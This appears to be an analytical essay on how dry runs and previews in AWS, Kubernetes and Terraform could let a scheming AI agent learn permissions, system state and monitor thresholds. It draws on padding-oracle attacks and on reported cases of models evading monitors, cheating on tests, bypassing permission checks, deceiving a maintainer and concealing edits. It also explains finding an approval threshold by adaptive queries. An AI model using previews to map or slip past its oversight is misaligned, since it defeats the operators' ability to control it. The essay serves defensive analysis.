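# Previews and dry runs as a source of information for a scheming AI agent

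## Agents, previews, monitors and scheming

Many computer systems can preview what an action would do before anyone carries it out. People who run databases and cloud services use these previews to catch mistakes, and so do AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by calling tools, for example to run commands or change records. Previews also show information about the system, which an agent with hidden aims could collect and use to act against it later. In security, gathering information for this purpose is called reconnaissance.

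Suppose a company asks an agent to clear inactive customer accounts out of a database. Before deleting anything, the agent previews which rows the deletion would remove and finds 4,200, including 60 that belong to customers with unpaid invoices. A careful agent that did not expect those 60 narrows the request, previews it again, and goes ahead once the list looks right. The company avoids having to restore the accounts from a backup, or losing them if it had no backup.

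An agent that wants to delete particular records without anyone noticing can use the same answer to learn which records exist and which ones it has permission to delete. The preview might also show that accounts with unpaid invoices can't be deleted, or that deleting more than 1,000 rows requires an administrator's approval, in which case the agent learns the threshold for human review. The preview hasn't changed any rows, and a log of the session would look much like the careful agent's.

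### What the terms mean

A preview is any report of what an action would do, given before its effects become permanent. The simplest is a query that lists the rows the action would affect. A dry run sends the real request through the real checks but stops without saving the result. A trial run executes the action in an isolated copy of the system, which the operator can roll back afterwards. An agent can learn from a dry run how the live checks respond to a request. A trial run mostly shows the action's effects, and it exposes the checks only if someone copied them along with the data.

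A monitor is a person, program or model that watches an agent's actions and can flag or stop them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as common for one language model to monitor another by reviewing its tool calls, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting), or both. An approver is a monitor that must allow an action before it takes effect, like the administrator in the example. A threshold is the level of suspicion or size at which a monitor or rule reacts. In the example it is 1,000 rows; for a language model that rates each action for suspicion from 0 to 100, it might be 70.

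### State, rules and verdicts

A preview can carry three kinds of information, and giving them away is not equally risky.

- The state of the system: which rows exist, how many there are, whose they are. This is what a preview is for, and without it nothing useful remains.
- The rules a request must satisfy, such as the one about unpaid invoices. These are usually the same for everyone and often stand in the documentation anyway. An honest agent needs them to correct its request.
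- The verdict of a monitor: whether it would flag or stop this particular action. A monitor that judges suspicion works partly because the agent cannot be sure what it will let through.

The 1,000-row limit falls between a rule and a verdict, because it is fixed but reveals when a person starts looking. True verdicts are a concern mostly when an agent can get many of them. A single answer reveals little about where a threshold lies, but a system that answers any number of chosen questions can end up revealing what its designers wanted to keep secret. Security researchers call such a system an oracle.

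Some products put all of this into one call. txfence's *Dry Run Mode*, which documents a small vendor's toolkit for agents that send cryptocurrency, describes a dry run that includes a policy check, time-based rules, a simulation of the transaction and a check against the approval threshold. It returns whether the transaction would proceed and a list of blockers. The dry run sends nothing to the blockchain and writes nothing to the audit log. This is sensible for a developer testing a policy, since rehearsals would clutter the log, but someone who reads only that log will not see which transfers the agent asked about and then dropped.

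### Scheming and what resembles it

Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal that the developers and users do not endorse, while appearing to cooperate. Definitions differ. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, requires that the model act knowingly. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, narrows the term in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) to a model's attempts to subvert its own or its successors' alignment and control mechanisms. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn, called scheming a new kind of insider threat. The comparison suits previews well because an employee planning a fraud already has a login and a reason to be in the system, and can ask what a command would do without anyone finding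 it odd.

Agents that are not scheming make the same requests, and sometimes do damage afterwards. An agent that misreads a preview and deletes the wrong rows has made an honest error. An overeager agent breaks a limit to finish the job its user set. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives examples from the company's own use. The model occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the company judged that the model was always trying to complete the user's task.

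An agent may also unknowingly work for a stranger who plants instructions in a web page or file, which the agent reads and takes as orders. How often this works depends heavily on the attacker. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. A much stronger automated attacker, which Gray Swan had optimized on the coding scenarios used in the test, succeeded in 57% of its attempts without extra safeguards and in 13% with them. All of the successes without extra safeguards came through an older model that takes over when a safety classifier blocks Fable 5.1. A misled agent has no hidden aim of its own, but that hardly matters for leaks, because whatever it learns from a preview may reach the person who planted the instructions.

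Telling these cases apart is difficult even with full access to what the model wrote. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. At first Anthropic attributed the incidents largely to an operational failure, since the models appeared to mistake the real internet for part of the simulation. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that explanation and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly asserting that nothing was real. When researchers reran the episode with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still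 found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight, so the diagnosis changed from something like honest error to overeager work, but not to scheming. An investigator who had only a list of the previews an agent had requested would have far less evidence.

A monitor can be useful without determining an agent's motive. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorized actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring should detect.

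### What tests of current models have found

Whether a model could scheme if told to is a separate question from whether it schemes unprompted, and the evidence on the two looks quite different.

Apollo Research showed in 2024 that leading models could scheme in controlled settings. Phuong and colleagues then ran 16 tests on seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with explicit instructions to be stealthy or to break rules. Five tests measured stealth, meaning the ability to carry out a secret side task despite a monitor. The other eleven measured situational awareness, which the paper defines to include seeking new information about active oversight. In those eleven, the researchers didn't tell the models what constraints they were under, because the tests were largely meant to measure whether the models could work that out. The models passed two of the five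 stealth tests and three of the eleven awareness tests. The paper's threshold for concern is 80% on both sets, so the researchers concluded that these models could not cause severe harm by scheming.

One of the two stealth tests that a model passed is closely related to previews. The agent sends emails for a user and has a secret goal of slipping forbidden information into some of them. The monitor never misjudges an email, but it scans only some of them, and the agent has to work out which ones. So at least one model of that generation could, when instructed, work out which emails a monitor scanned. In another test, which required hiding all evidence of sabotage, the models failed in all 50 attempts.

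Those models are now old, so their results are less reassuring. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 one of the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. On LinuxArena, one of its tests of this ability, the model succeeded undetected in 13.9% of attempts with extended reasoning and 22% without it. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached 15% against the weaker monitor then in use. Anthropic concluded that the newer model was not significantly better at undermining the company's current oversight, because the monitor had improved too.

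There is much less evidence that models scheme of their own accord. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in internal use found no overtly malicious actions and no long-horizon strategic deception or evasion of oversight. The company nevertheless raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card for the November successor, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was still low.

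Plain rule-breaking is far more common. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five took shortcuts that were out of scope or against the rules, at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Some of them probed the test harness, the software that runs the test. That looks like reconnaissance, though it served the goal the testers had set. The models called their conduct wrong less than half the time when asked afterwards whether they had cheated.

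An incident that AISI reported in August 2026 is the hardest case to classify. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes how an agent running on Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a real open-source project, invented online identities and pressed one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer, in effect an approver, rejected the code. AISI counted 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

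The agent acted covertly, and nobody had specifically asked it to deceive, but it was still trying to complete a hacking exercise. AISI had also deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the developers' cybersecurity filters. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker that a system asked to hack will hack, and that talk of "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incident. Hobbhahn was more worried, because agents from several developers keep using methods their operators had not authorized. Mitchell seems right that the agent was pursuing an assigned goal, but the concealment is harder to dismiss, because information about monitors is as useful to an agent that hides its tracks for an assigned task as to one that hides them for its own ends.

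Circumstances also affect whether an agent acts on an inclination to scheme. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for agents, found that pressure can prompt a model to reason about scheming, though the model does not always act on that reasoning. Some agents schemed without any explicit reasoning about it. The paper concludes that the risk depends partly on whether an agent's environment makes covert action easy, and previews are part of that environment.

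One reason to discount the reassuring results somewhat is that models increasingly recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema fairly objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much this changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. Another reason is that monitoring during real use is getting harder. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening, some faster than expected, and *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is better at avoiding monitoring. Not observing scheming is therefore weaker evidence that models don't scheme than it would have been two years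 ago.

### From this evidence to previews

AI control is research on safeguards meant to work even if the model is trying to defeat them. Researchers plan as if a given model might be scheming, without taking a position on whether it is.

For anyone who adopts that stance, what a model can learn about its safeguards matters well before there is proof of bad intent. The concern about previews, though, is inferred from related evidence. Previews show state and rules, and sometimes verdicts. Some models can work out how oversight operates when researchers tell them to, and some agents have broken limits and covered it up without being told to. This suggests that a scheming agent could benefit from previews. Each step has some support, but that is weaker evidence than observing an agent use previews to scheme.

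A single web query, which did not cover research papers or news, found no published case of an agent using a dry run to study a monitor. It returned product documentation, including txfence's, and could easily have missed a case. Of the known incidents, the closest in motive is probably the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI agents carried out apparently to learn how an evaluation scored them. The DeepMind email test is closer in method, but the researchers supplied the motive.

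## What dry runs in AWS, Kubernetes and Terraform reveal

How much an agent could learn from previews depends on the system it works in. Many companies use AWS, Kubernetes and Terraform, and all three have detailed public documentation. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, rents out servers, storage and other services. Kubernetes is open-source software that runs applications on a group of machines, called a cluster. Terraform, a HashiCorp tool, creates and changes cloud infrastructure to match text files in which engineers describe it.

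People find ways to test whether a request will work even where no official preview exists. AWS added a dry run to Kinesis Data Streams, a service that carries records between applications, only in September 2026. Before that, according to AWS's *Amazon Kinesis Data Streams now supports a dry run feature* (2026), customers often tested their permissions by sending a request designed to fail at a later check, such as a record above the maximum size. If AWS raised the limit, the test could succeed and write an unwanted record into a live stream. Taking dry runs away would therefore not stop people or agents from finding out what they are allowed to do, and some would find out through real requests, with a greater risk of accidents.

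### AWS and the caller's permissions

Programs control AWS by sending requests to its API. In EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, a caller can add a parameter called DryRun to a request. AWS's *Query requests for Amazon EC2* describes it as a way to check whether the caller has the required permissions without making the request. The response is DryRunOperation if the caller has them and UnauthorizedOperation if not. An agent can therefore find out whether it is allowed to shut down a test server without shutting it down.

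A positive answer from an EC2 dry run may not rule out every cause of failure. AWS's *Error codes for the Amazon EC2 API* explains that DryRunOperation means the request would have succeeded, but EC2 rejects requests for reasons other than a lack of permission. For example, the disk image named in the request may not exist, the account may have reached its limit on running servers, or a parameter may be invalid. The list doesn't specify which of these errors a dry run can return.

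That gap also affects what a dry run discloses, because the explanation in a parameter error can describe the account's own resources. In one of AWS's examples, a launch request combines a subnet and a set of firewall rules from two different private networks. A caller who receives that error learns that the subnet and the rules belong to different networks. If dry runs return such errors, they reveal some of the account's state as well as the caller's permissions.

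AWS reveals less about why it denies a request. Some operations return UnauthorizedOperation with an encoded message. AWS's *DecodeAuthorizationMessage* explains that the message is encoded because the details can include privileged information that the requester should not see. A requester without separate permission to decode the message learns only that the request was denied. The decoded message shows whether a rule explicitly forbade the request or no rule allowed it, along with the requester's identity, the action, the resource and the values of conditions such as the labels on a server.

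Denials that don't give a reason also hinder honest users. AWS's *Troubleshooting API request errors* explains that launching a server into a particular subnet requires permissions for seven kinds of resource. An administrator can easily leave one out. In AWS's example, the user lacks permission for storage volumes and can launch only some kinds of server. An agent that gets a bare denial can't tell which resource it lacks permission for, so it has to ask an administrator or guess. Whoever writes refusal messages for AI agents also has to decide how much to explain.

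Dry runs in KMS, the service that stores encryption keys and uses them on a customer's behalf, explicitly check the parameters as well as the permissions. AWS's *Testing your permissions* lists 15 operations that accept them, including encrypting, decrypting, signing, and granting or withdrawing someone's right to use a key. A KMS dry run always ends in an error, and the type of error is the answer:

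- DryRunOperationException means that the real request would succeed. The caller learns that it can perform this operation with this key, and that it has filled in the request correctly.
- AccessDeniedException means that the caller may not perform the operation on that key. The caller learns one limit of its own permissions.
- ValidationException means that a parameter is wrong. This mostly reveals how to format a request, which AWS publishes anyway.

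A dry run in AWS KMS shows whether the caller has permission for an operation, but it returns no keys or decrypted data, so it reveals very little about what the system contains. The result is still useful because permissions depend on key policies, user policies, individual grants and rules for access from other accounts, and working out their combined effect by hand can be slow. An honest agent can confirm before a nightly backup that it will be able to encrypt the files, while an agent with hidden aims can use the same check to confirm that it has access its task doesn't require.

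A dry run checks whether the caller has permission for an action, so callers don't need that permission to send one. New users can't create or modify anything in EC2 until an administrator allows it, but with valid credentials they can send a dry run and get an answer.

AWS bills a KMS dry run like any other request, and a dry run of a decryption counts against the same quota as a real one. EC2 limits the rate of requests for each account and region, which AWS says helps the service's performance. Kinesis has a separate limit of one dry run per second for each stream, which still allows 86,400 a day. Limits like these can protect a secret that takes millions of requests to extract, but they do little to hide permissions, because a single dry run is enough to find out whether a caller may use a given key.

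### What the AWS audit log keeps

The audit log is a better safeguard than the quotas if somebody reads it. CloudTrail, AWS's log of API calls, is active as soon as a customer opens an account. AWS states that CloudTrail records every EC2 call, including who made it, when, from which address and with what parameters. It also states that customers can view a history of the past 90 days, which nobody can alter. According to the KMS documentation, the results of dry runs appear in the log.

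The evidence about dry runs in EC2 is more informal. In *CloudTrail*, a thread on AWS's community forum re:Post, a customer complains that entries marked DryRunOperation are creating a lot of noise in the company's monitoring platform. One reply recommends keeping the entries in the log but filtering them out of alerts and searches. Another suggests a storage product that can exclude them before analysis.

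Filtering the alerts is a sensible response to the customer's problem, since most dry runs are presumably harmless and too many alerts make people ignore the important ones. But a company that follows the advice may have a complete record of an agent's dry runs that nobody looks at until something has gone wrong. Counting each caller's dry runs and investigating unusual patterns would take more work but make better use of the log.

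Records of KMS requests can go missing for a similar reason. According to AWS's *Logging management events*, routine operations such as encryption and decryption typically produce more than 99% of KMS events. AWS lets customers exclude KMS events from a trail, the copy of the log that they keep for longer, but the 90-day history still includes them. AWS warns in its documentation for the European Sovereign Cloud that excluding KMS events can obscure the use of keys, and adds that CloudTrail logs the change of setting.

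According to the same documentation, when someone in one account asks to use a key that belongs to another and KMS denies access, only the requester's account logs the request. If that holds for dry runs too, the owner of a key can't count on seeing who has tested their access to it.

Kinesis dry runs are the least likely to leave a record. AWS's *Test your permissions and request inputs with dry run* explains that they check permissions, parameters and whether the stream exists, and that a failed check produces the same error as the real operation would. CloudTrail logs them only if the customer has turned on data events, which are off by default and cost extra. The effect is similar to that in txfence, which keeps dry runs out of its audit log, although Amazon's reason is probably the volume of records that pass through a stream.

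A Kinesis dry run can succeed even when the real request would fail. It doesn't test whether the caller may use the KMS key that protects an encrypted stream, and AWS tells customers to check that separately.

### Kubernetes and the accurate answer

Kubernetes has two kinds of preview, and comparing them shows why accurate previews disclose more. The older kind runs on the user's computer. It prints the object that the user's tool would send but never contacts the server, so it can't reveal how the server would respond, and it misses many errors. For example, only the server validates names for custom resources, according to the 2019 Kubernetes blog post *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff*. A local preview also can't show how the object will change after it is sent. The server fills in default values, other programs may change fields, and merging a change into an existing object can have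 surprising effects, such as a list in an unexpected order.

Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design proposal for a better version, moved the preview to the server. Its goal was to let users see whether a request would have succeeded and what would have happened, with a response as close as possible to the real one. Suppose an agent wants to create an object called "billing", which describes an application for the cluster to run. A server-side dry run goes like this:

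1. The agent sends the ordinary request to create the object, with a parameter that marks it as a dry run.
2. The server checks whether the agent has permission. Kubernetes derives the permission it needs from the type of HTTP request, which is the same for a dry run as for the real thing. The agent must therefore have the right to create the object, and the right to read it is not enough.
3. The server fills in default values and validates the object. If the request changes an existing object, the server also merges the change into it.
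4. Admission controllers examine the object. These are programs that enforce the cluster's policies, such as a limit on the resources a team may use. They can reject the object, and some can change it.
5. The storage layer receives an instruction not to save the object, and returns success anyway.
6. The agent gets the finished object back with the normal status code, including the defaults and changes from the earlier steps. The server leaves a few fields empty, such as the unique identifier, because a real request would generate a different value.

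If an object called "billing" already exists, a dry run that tries to create it returns the error AlreadyExists. A dry run of a change to an object that doesn't exist returns NotFound. KEP-576 calls for both errors so that a dry run behaves like a regular request. If a preview approved a name already in use, the agent could go ahead and the real request would fail. A later update to the proposal reports that the feature allowed people to validate and understand the changes going into their clusters. Developers also used the dry-run feature to build kubectl diff, which compares the live object with the dry-run result and shows only the differences.

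Each of these improvements over the local preview also gives the caller information about the cluster. An AlreadyExists error confirms that a name is in use. The returned object contains whatever the admission controllers added, and a rejection can reveal a policy. It would be hard to design a dry run that avoids these disclosures.

To match the real answer, a preview has to contain the same information, and a designer who leaves some of it out also withholds it from honest users.

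An accurate dry run reveals nothing that the real request wouldn't. An agent with permission to create objects could always learn that a name was taken by trying to use it. But when a real attempt succeeds, the cluster contains a new object, which a colleague may notice and the agent may have to explain. A dry run leaves the cluster unchanged, which makes it safe for a careful agent and also less risky for one that is only gathering information. The permission check limits which agents benefit, because an agent that isn't allowed to make a change is refused before the later steps and doesn't see the finished object.

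KEP-576 also had to prevent previews from having side effects. Some admission controllers do more than approve or reject requests. The one that enforces quotas, for example, adjusts the available quota with each request, so repeated previews could tie up a team's quota without creating anything. The server therefore marks each dry run so that controllers can avoid such changes. Operators can also connect external programs, called webhooks, as admission controllers, but each must be declared free of side effects during dry runs. Without that declaration, the server rejects any dry run that would involve the webhook, even if it would accept the real request.

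A policy check that can tell a dry run from a real request can also treat the two differently. An operator could use this to record dry runs separately or to give shorter explanations for them. It could also weaken oversight by accident. An alert to the security team is arguably a side effect, so a programmer who removes all side effects from dry runs may remove the alert too. KEP-576 doesn't discuss either possibility. It also doesn't cover audit logs, so an operator who wants a record of dry runs would need to check that the cluster logs them.

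Admission controllers could also reveal a monitor's verdict on a request, because operators and software makers can write them to check almost anything. Knative, an add-on for running applications on Kubernetes, has its own webhooks, and Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* confirms that dry runs call them. If an operator added a webhook that blocked suspicious-looking requests, and declared it free of side effects, an agent could use a dry run to learn whether it would block a particular request. A monitor that reads logs afterwards wouldn't reveal its verdict this way, but it also couldn't stop a request before it took effect.

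### Terraform and the saved plan

Terraform's preview, called a plan, lists the necessary changes, which Terraform works out itself without sending them to the cloud provider as real requests. A plan is therefore not strictly a dry run, and one that looks fine can still fail when someone applies it.

HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains that, by default, Terraform first reads the current state of existing servers, databases and other objects. It then compares the engineers' configuration with that state and proposes actions that would make the two match. A plan might propose creating one database, changing a firewall rule and destroying two servers. As in Kubernetes, an accurate preview depends on checking the real system. Users can skip the reading step to save time, but Terraform then ignores changes made outside it, and the plan may be incomplete or incorrect.

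Plans can also go out of date. HashiCorp calls an unsaved plan speculative and warns that other changes made in the meantime might alter its effect, so users should check the final plan again before applying it. If the user saves the plan to a file and later passes that file to the apply command, Terraform performs only the changes listed in the plan, according to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*.

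Terraform's saved plan is probably the most valuable feature of the three systems for overseeing agents. In AWS and Kubernetes, the real request is separate from the dry run, so an approver who has seen the preview must trust the agent to send the same request again. With a saved plan, the approver can review the file and then have Terraform apply that same file. This protects against an agent that makes a mistake between the preview and the change, and against one that never intended to keep to the preview.

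The protection holds only if the agent has no other way to make changes. Without a saved plan file, `terraform apply` generates a new plan and prompts whoever is running it for approval, so an agent that runs the command and answers the prompt can approve its own changes.

Saved Terraform plans can also expose sensitive data, because the file contains the full configuration, the input variables and all the values associated with the planned changes. Terraform stores sensitive values in the file as readable text, even when it hides them on screen, and HashiCorp advises users to treat the files as potentially sensitive. A reviewer needs detail to judge a change, but the agent may not need all of it. An agent that runs the plan command itself normally sees the result before the reviewer does. Caper, a system for AI agents, shows a trial run to the reviewer before the agent.

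HashiCorp recommends saved plans to users who want to make many exploratory plans and then choose one to apply. An agent that makes ten plans and applies one is therefore following the company's advice, and the nine unused plans are not in themselves a warning sign.

### Accident and malice

HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, groups infrastructure into workspaces, each with its own variables, state and logs. Administrators can give a team read, plan, write or admin permission in a workspace. HashiCorp's *Security model* warns that plan permission is equivalent to write permission from a security perspective, even though a plan doesn't change the infrastructure.

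In HCP Terraform, planning and applying happen in the same security context. Both can execute arbitrary code, and both have access to all of the workspace's variables, configuration and state, which may include database passwords. HCP Terraform can hide the state and sensitive variables in its web interface, but Terraform still has to read them to make a plan. Anyone who can upload a configuration and start a run therefore has indirect access to them.

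HashiCorp explains that the plan permission protects against accidental runs and is not meant to stop malicious actors from reaching sensitive data. It is still useful, because a person with plan permission can't apply a faulty change by pressing the wrong button. HashiCorp likewise describes the automatic policy checks that organizations can add to HCP Terraform as guardrails and "not a security boundary". Terraform also tries to keep secrets out of its logs, but HashiCorp promises only its best efforts and presents this as a way to reduce accidental exposure.

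The same distinction applies to AI agents. Limiting an agent to plan permission is a reasonable safeguard if the agent's only fault is making mistakes. It is less reliable against an overeager agent, since Claude models sometimes worked around broken permission checks in Anthropic's internal use. HashiCorp's account implies that a company should treat plan permission as write permission for a scheming agent. Companies that take the AI control approach therefore shouldn't consider an agent read-only just because it can't apply its plans.

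Some agents may be able to start plans even though nobody decided to let them. HCP Terraform can connect to the repository where a company keeps its code. By default, a new commit then queues a plan, and a pull request (a proposal to change the code) starts a speculative plan. HCP Terraform has no information about who has which rights in the repository and doesn't link its own user accounts to the accounts there. A coding agent that can open pull requests may therefore trigger plans even if it has no HCP Terraform account.

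HashiCorp advises customers to give only trusted operators access to connected repositories, and to turn off speculative plans if untrusted users can open pull requests. Pull requests from forks, which are separate copies of a repository, don't trigger plans automatically.

Turning off speculative plans makes review harder. HashiCorp describes them as a way for developers to verify the effect of their changes before code review. Without them, a reviewer has to infer the effect from the code or run a plan by hand. For a company that mainly worries about honest mistakes, turning them off could easily be riskier than leaving them on.

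A company that keeps automatic plans can still limit what they expose. HashiCorp recommends temporary credentials, so that a leaked one soon stops working. HCP Terraform generates them for each operation, and they expire when it ends. HashiCorp also recommends sharing state only between workspaces that need it, and using only trusted modules (reusable components) and providers (plug-ins). Even with these measures, the plan contains a description of the infrastructure, which reviewers need.

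HCP Terraform shows the logs of a plan to every user with read access to the workspace. That helps colleagues see what an agent has been planning. An agent with read access can also learn from other people's plans without running any of its own.

### The three interfaces compared

None of these interfaces returns a monitor's judgement of suspicion as standard, and they differ most in how much state they reveal.

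| Preview | State | Rules | Verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS dry run (EC2 and KMS) | Little beyond the caller's own access | Whether the caller has permission; in KMS, also whether the parameters are valid | None documented |
| Kubernetes server-side dry run | Whether an object exists, and how the finished object would look | Default values, validation errors and policy rejections | Only if the operator has made a monitor part of the admission checks |
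| Terraform plan | Existing infrastructure and proposed changes, sometimes including secrets | Little in the plan itself; HCP Terraform can add policy checks | None in the plan; an approver can decide after reading it |

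## How padding errors exposed encrypted messages

A dry run in AWS or Kubernetes mostly reveals what the real request would have revealed. Cryptographers have been dealing with a worse leak since the 1990s. Servers returned a short error when they received a badly formatted message, and researchers found that an attacker could use this error to read other people's encrypted messages without the key. The error gave honest users useful feedback, as dry-run errors do. Programmers needed several attempts to stop the leak.

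### How much a yes or no can reveal

An oracle is a system whose responses reveal a secret, even if nobody built it to answer questions. A server that accepts some messages and rejects others is an oracle if the outcome depends on secret data and the sender can tell whether a message was accepted.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, because it only divides the remaining possibilities into two groups. Ten answers can distinguish at most 2^10, or 1,024, possibilities. Finding the right one among N equally likely possibilities therefore takes at least log₂ N answers on average.

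Suppose a company requires approval for deletions above a certain number of rows, and an agent knows only that the limit is one of 1,024 possible numbers. If a preview shows whether a deletion of a given size would need approval, the agent can find the limit with ten previews, because each one can rule out half of the remaining numbers. This works only if the agent sees each result before choosing the next size to preview. If it had to choose every size in advance, it would need 1,023 previews to be sure of finding the limit. Cryptographers call an attack adaptive when later questions depend on earlier answers.

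A yes-or-no answer carries an average of one bit of information when yes and no are equally likely, and less otherwise. If the chance of a yes is 1 in 256, the answer carries about 0.04 bits on average, because it is nearly always no, as the attacker expects. If the attacker can predict the answer with certainty, it gives them no information.

### A million questions about a format

Padding is filler that gives a message the length or format that an encryption method needs. With the RSA method, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the owner of the matching private key can decrypt it. Under the RSA standard PKCS #1, the sender puts two fixed bytes at the front, then at least eight random bytes, then a zero to mark the end of the padding, and then the message. After decrypting, the server looks for this pattern to find where the message starts. Reporting an error seems reasonable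 if the pattern is missing, because the message may have been damaged on the way or the sender's software may have a bug.

Bleichenbacher's 1998 paper *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard* showed that this report was enough to decrypt a message. An attacker who has recorded an encrypted message can't read it, but RSA lets anyone multiply the hidden message by a chosen number without decrypting it. The attacker sends the altered version to the server, which almost always finds the wrong format and returns an error. When there is no error, the attacker knows that the product (strictly, its remainder after division by a number in the public key) begins with the two fixed bytes. This places it in a narrow range and rules out most candidates for the original message. The remaining candidates help the attacker choose the next multiplier. Once they form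 a single range, each success cuts that range roughly in half, until one number is left.

For a 1,024-bit key, Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack takes slightly more than a million (about 2^20) questions. In tests with 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys, the attack took between 300,000 and 2 million. The formula behind the estimate shows how much it helps to choose questions based on earlier answers. At first the attacker guesses blindly, and only about one altered message in 360,000 has the right format, so finding the first few successes takes almost all of the million questions. After that, the attacker knows enough to choose multipliers that succeed about once in 11 attempts, and the roughly 1,000 halvings take only about 11,000 questions.

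Some yes-or-no answers leak information much faster than others. Bleichenbacher recommended moving to version 2 of PKCS #1, which was not vulnerable to his attack. In 2001 Manger described an attack on version 2 that needs only a little more than log₂ n questions, where n is the public key's modulus. For a 1,024-bit key that is slightly over 1,000 questions, so each answer yields almost a full bit, compared with about a thousandth of a bit in Bleichenbacher's attack.

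The attacker didn't need an account or a password. SSL, the forerunner of the TLS protocol that now protects web traffic, required the client to prove that it knew the secret it had sent, but only after the server had already reacted to the format. Hal Finney checked three SSL servers for Bleichenbacher's paper. Only one revealed nothing to an attacker. Another verified only the format, and the third made all the right checks but returned a different error for each kind of failure, so the attack still worked.

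### Reading a message from its last byte

In 2002, Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* showed that the same kind of error endangered encryption in which both sides share one key. These methods often work on blocks of a fixed length, such as 8 bytes. If a message is one byte short of a full block, the sender adds one byte with the value 1, and if it is three bytes short, the sender adds three bytes, each with the value 3. The recipient decrypts the message, checks that the last bytes follow this rule, and removes them.

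In CBC, a common way of linking the blocks, the recipient combines each decrypted block with the encrypted block before it. Someone who alters the earlier block therefore changes the decrypted text in a known way, even without knowing what the text is. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The attacker takes one block of a recorded message and sends it to the server behind a block of their own.
2. They vary the last byte of their own block until the server accepts the padding. The decrypted text now most likely ends in 1, and because the attacker knows what change produced the 1, they can calculate the original byte.
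3. They repeat this for the byte before it, aiming for two bytes with the value 2, and continue until they reach the front of the block.

A byte has 256 possible values, so finding one takes 128 queries to the server on average, and a block of 8 bytes takes 1,024. A message of 2,000 characters would take about 256,000, and the attacker never learns the key. The message leaks because the server decrypts whatever it receives and then reports whether the padding is valid, which reveals information about the message even though the padding itself is worthless to the attacker.

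Vaudenay found that the attack was much easier against some protocols than others. In TLS, a padding error ended the connection and made the key useless, so an attacker could test only one guess about a byte, with a 1 in 256 chance of being right, before having to start again. Vaudenay called this a bomb oracle, because it either gives an answer or explodes. WTLS, a version of TLS for mobile phones, sent its warnings unencrypted and usually kept the connection open after an error, because phones of the time were too slow to keep setting up new ones. This saved honest users from having to reconnect, but it also let an attacker keep guessing.

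IPsec, which encrypts traffic between networks, discarded messages with bad padding and logged the event without replying to the sender. Vaudenay thought an attacker could probably still tell that the padding was bad from the recipient's inactivity or from what the log's auditor did next.

### Identical errors and the clock

The obvious repair was to return the same error for every failure. TLS 1.0 had one error for bad padding and another for a bad message authentication code, a tag that the sender calculates with a shared key so that the recipient can detect changes to the message. According to OpenSSL's *Security of CBC Ciphersuites in SSL/TLS* (2004), the widely used OpenSSL software merged the two errors in December 2001. The same notes warn that a log file could reveal which error occurred. TLS encrypts its errors, but if a server logs the two kinds differently, an attacker who can't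 open the log may be able to tell them apart by how much the file grows.

The error messages were now identical, but they still arrived at different times, because OpenSSL skipped the authentication tag check and responded sooner when the padding was wrong. Researchers in Lausanne described this in February 2003, and OpenSSL began checking a tag even when the padding was wrong. The researchers had also found a way to continue the attack even though each error closed the connection. Some programs reconnect automatically and send the same password in the same place each time, so an attacker can test one guess per connection and combine the results.

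A tiny timing difference remained, because checking a tag takes slightly longer for a longer message, and a server can't determine a message's length when the padding is invalid. The standards for TLS 1.1 and 1.2 mentioned this difference and said that "it is not believed to be large enough to be exploitable". *Lucky Thirteen*, by AlFardan and Paterson, showed in 2013 that it could be exploited. The server computes the tag in chunks, so 55 bytes take four steps and 56 bytes take five. The researchers chose the length of their altered messages so that at least two bytes of valid padding left no more than 55 bytes to check, while any other ending left 56 or 57. The 13 bytes of header data that TLS includes in the calculation helped place these lengths on either side of the boundary and gave the attack its name.

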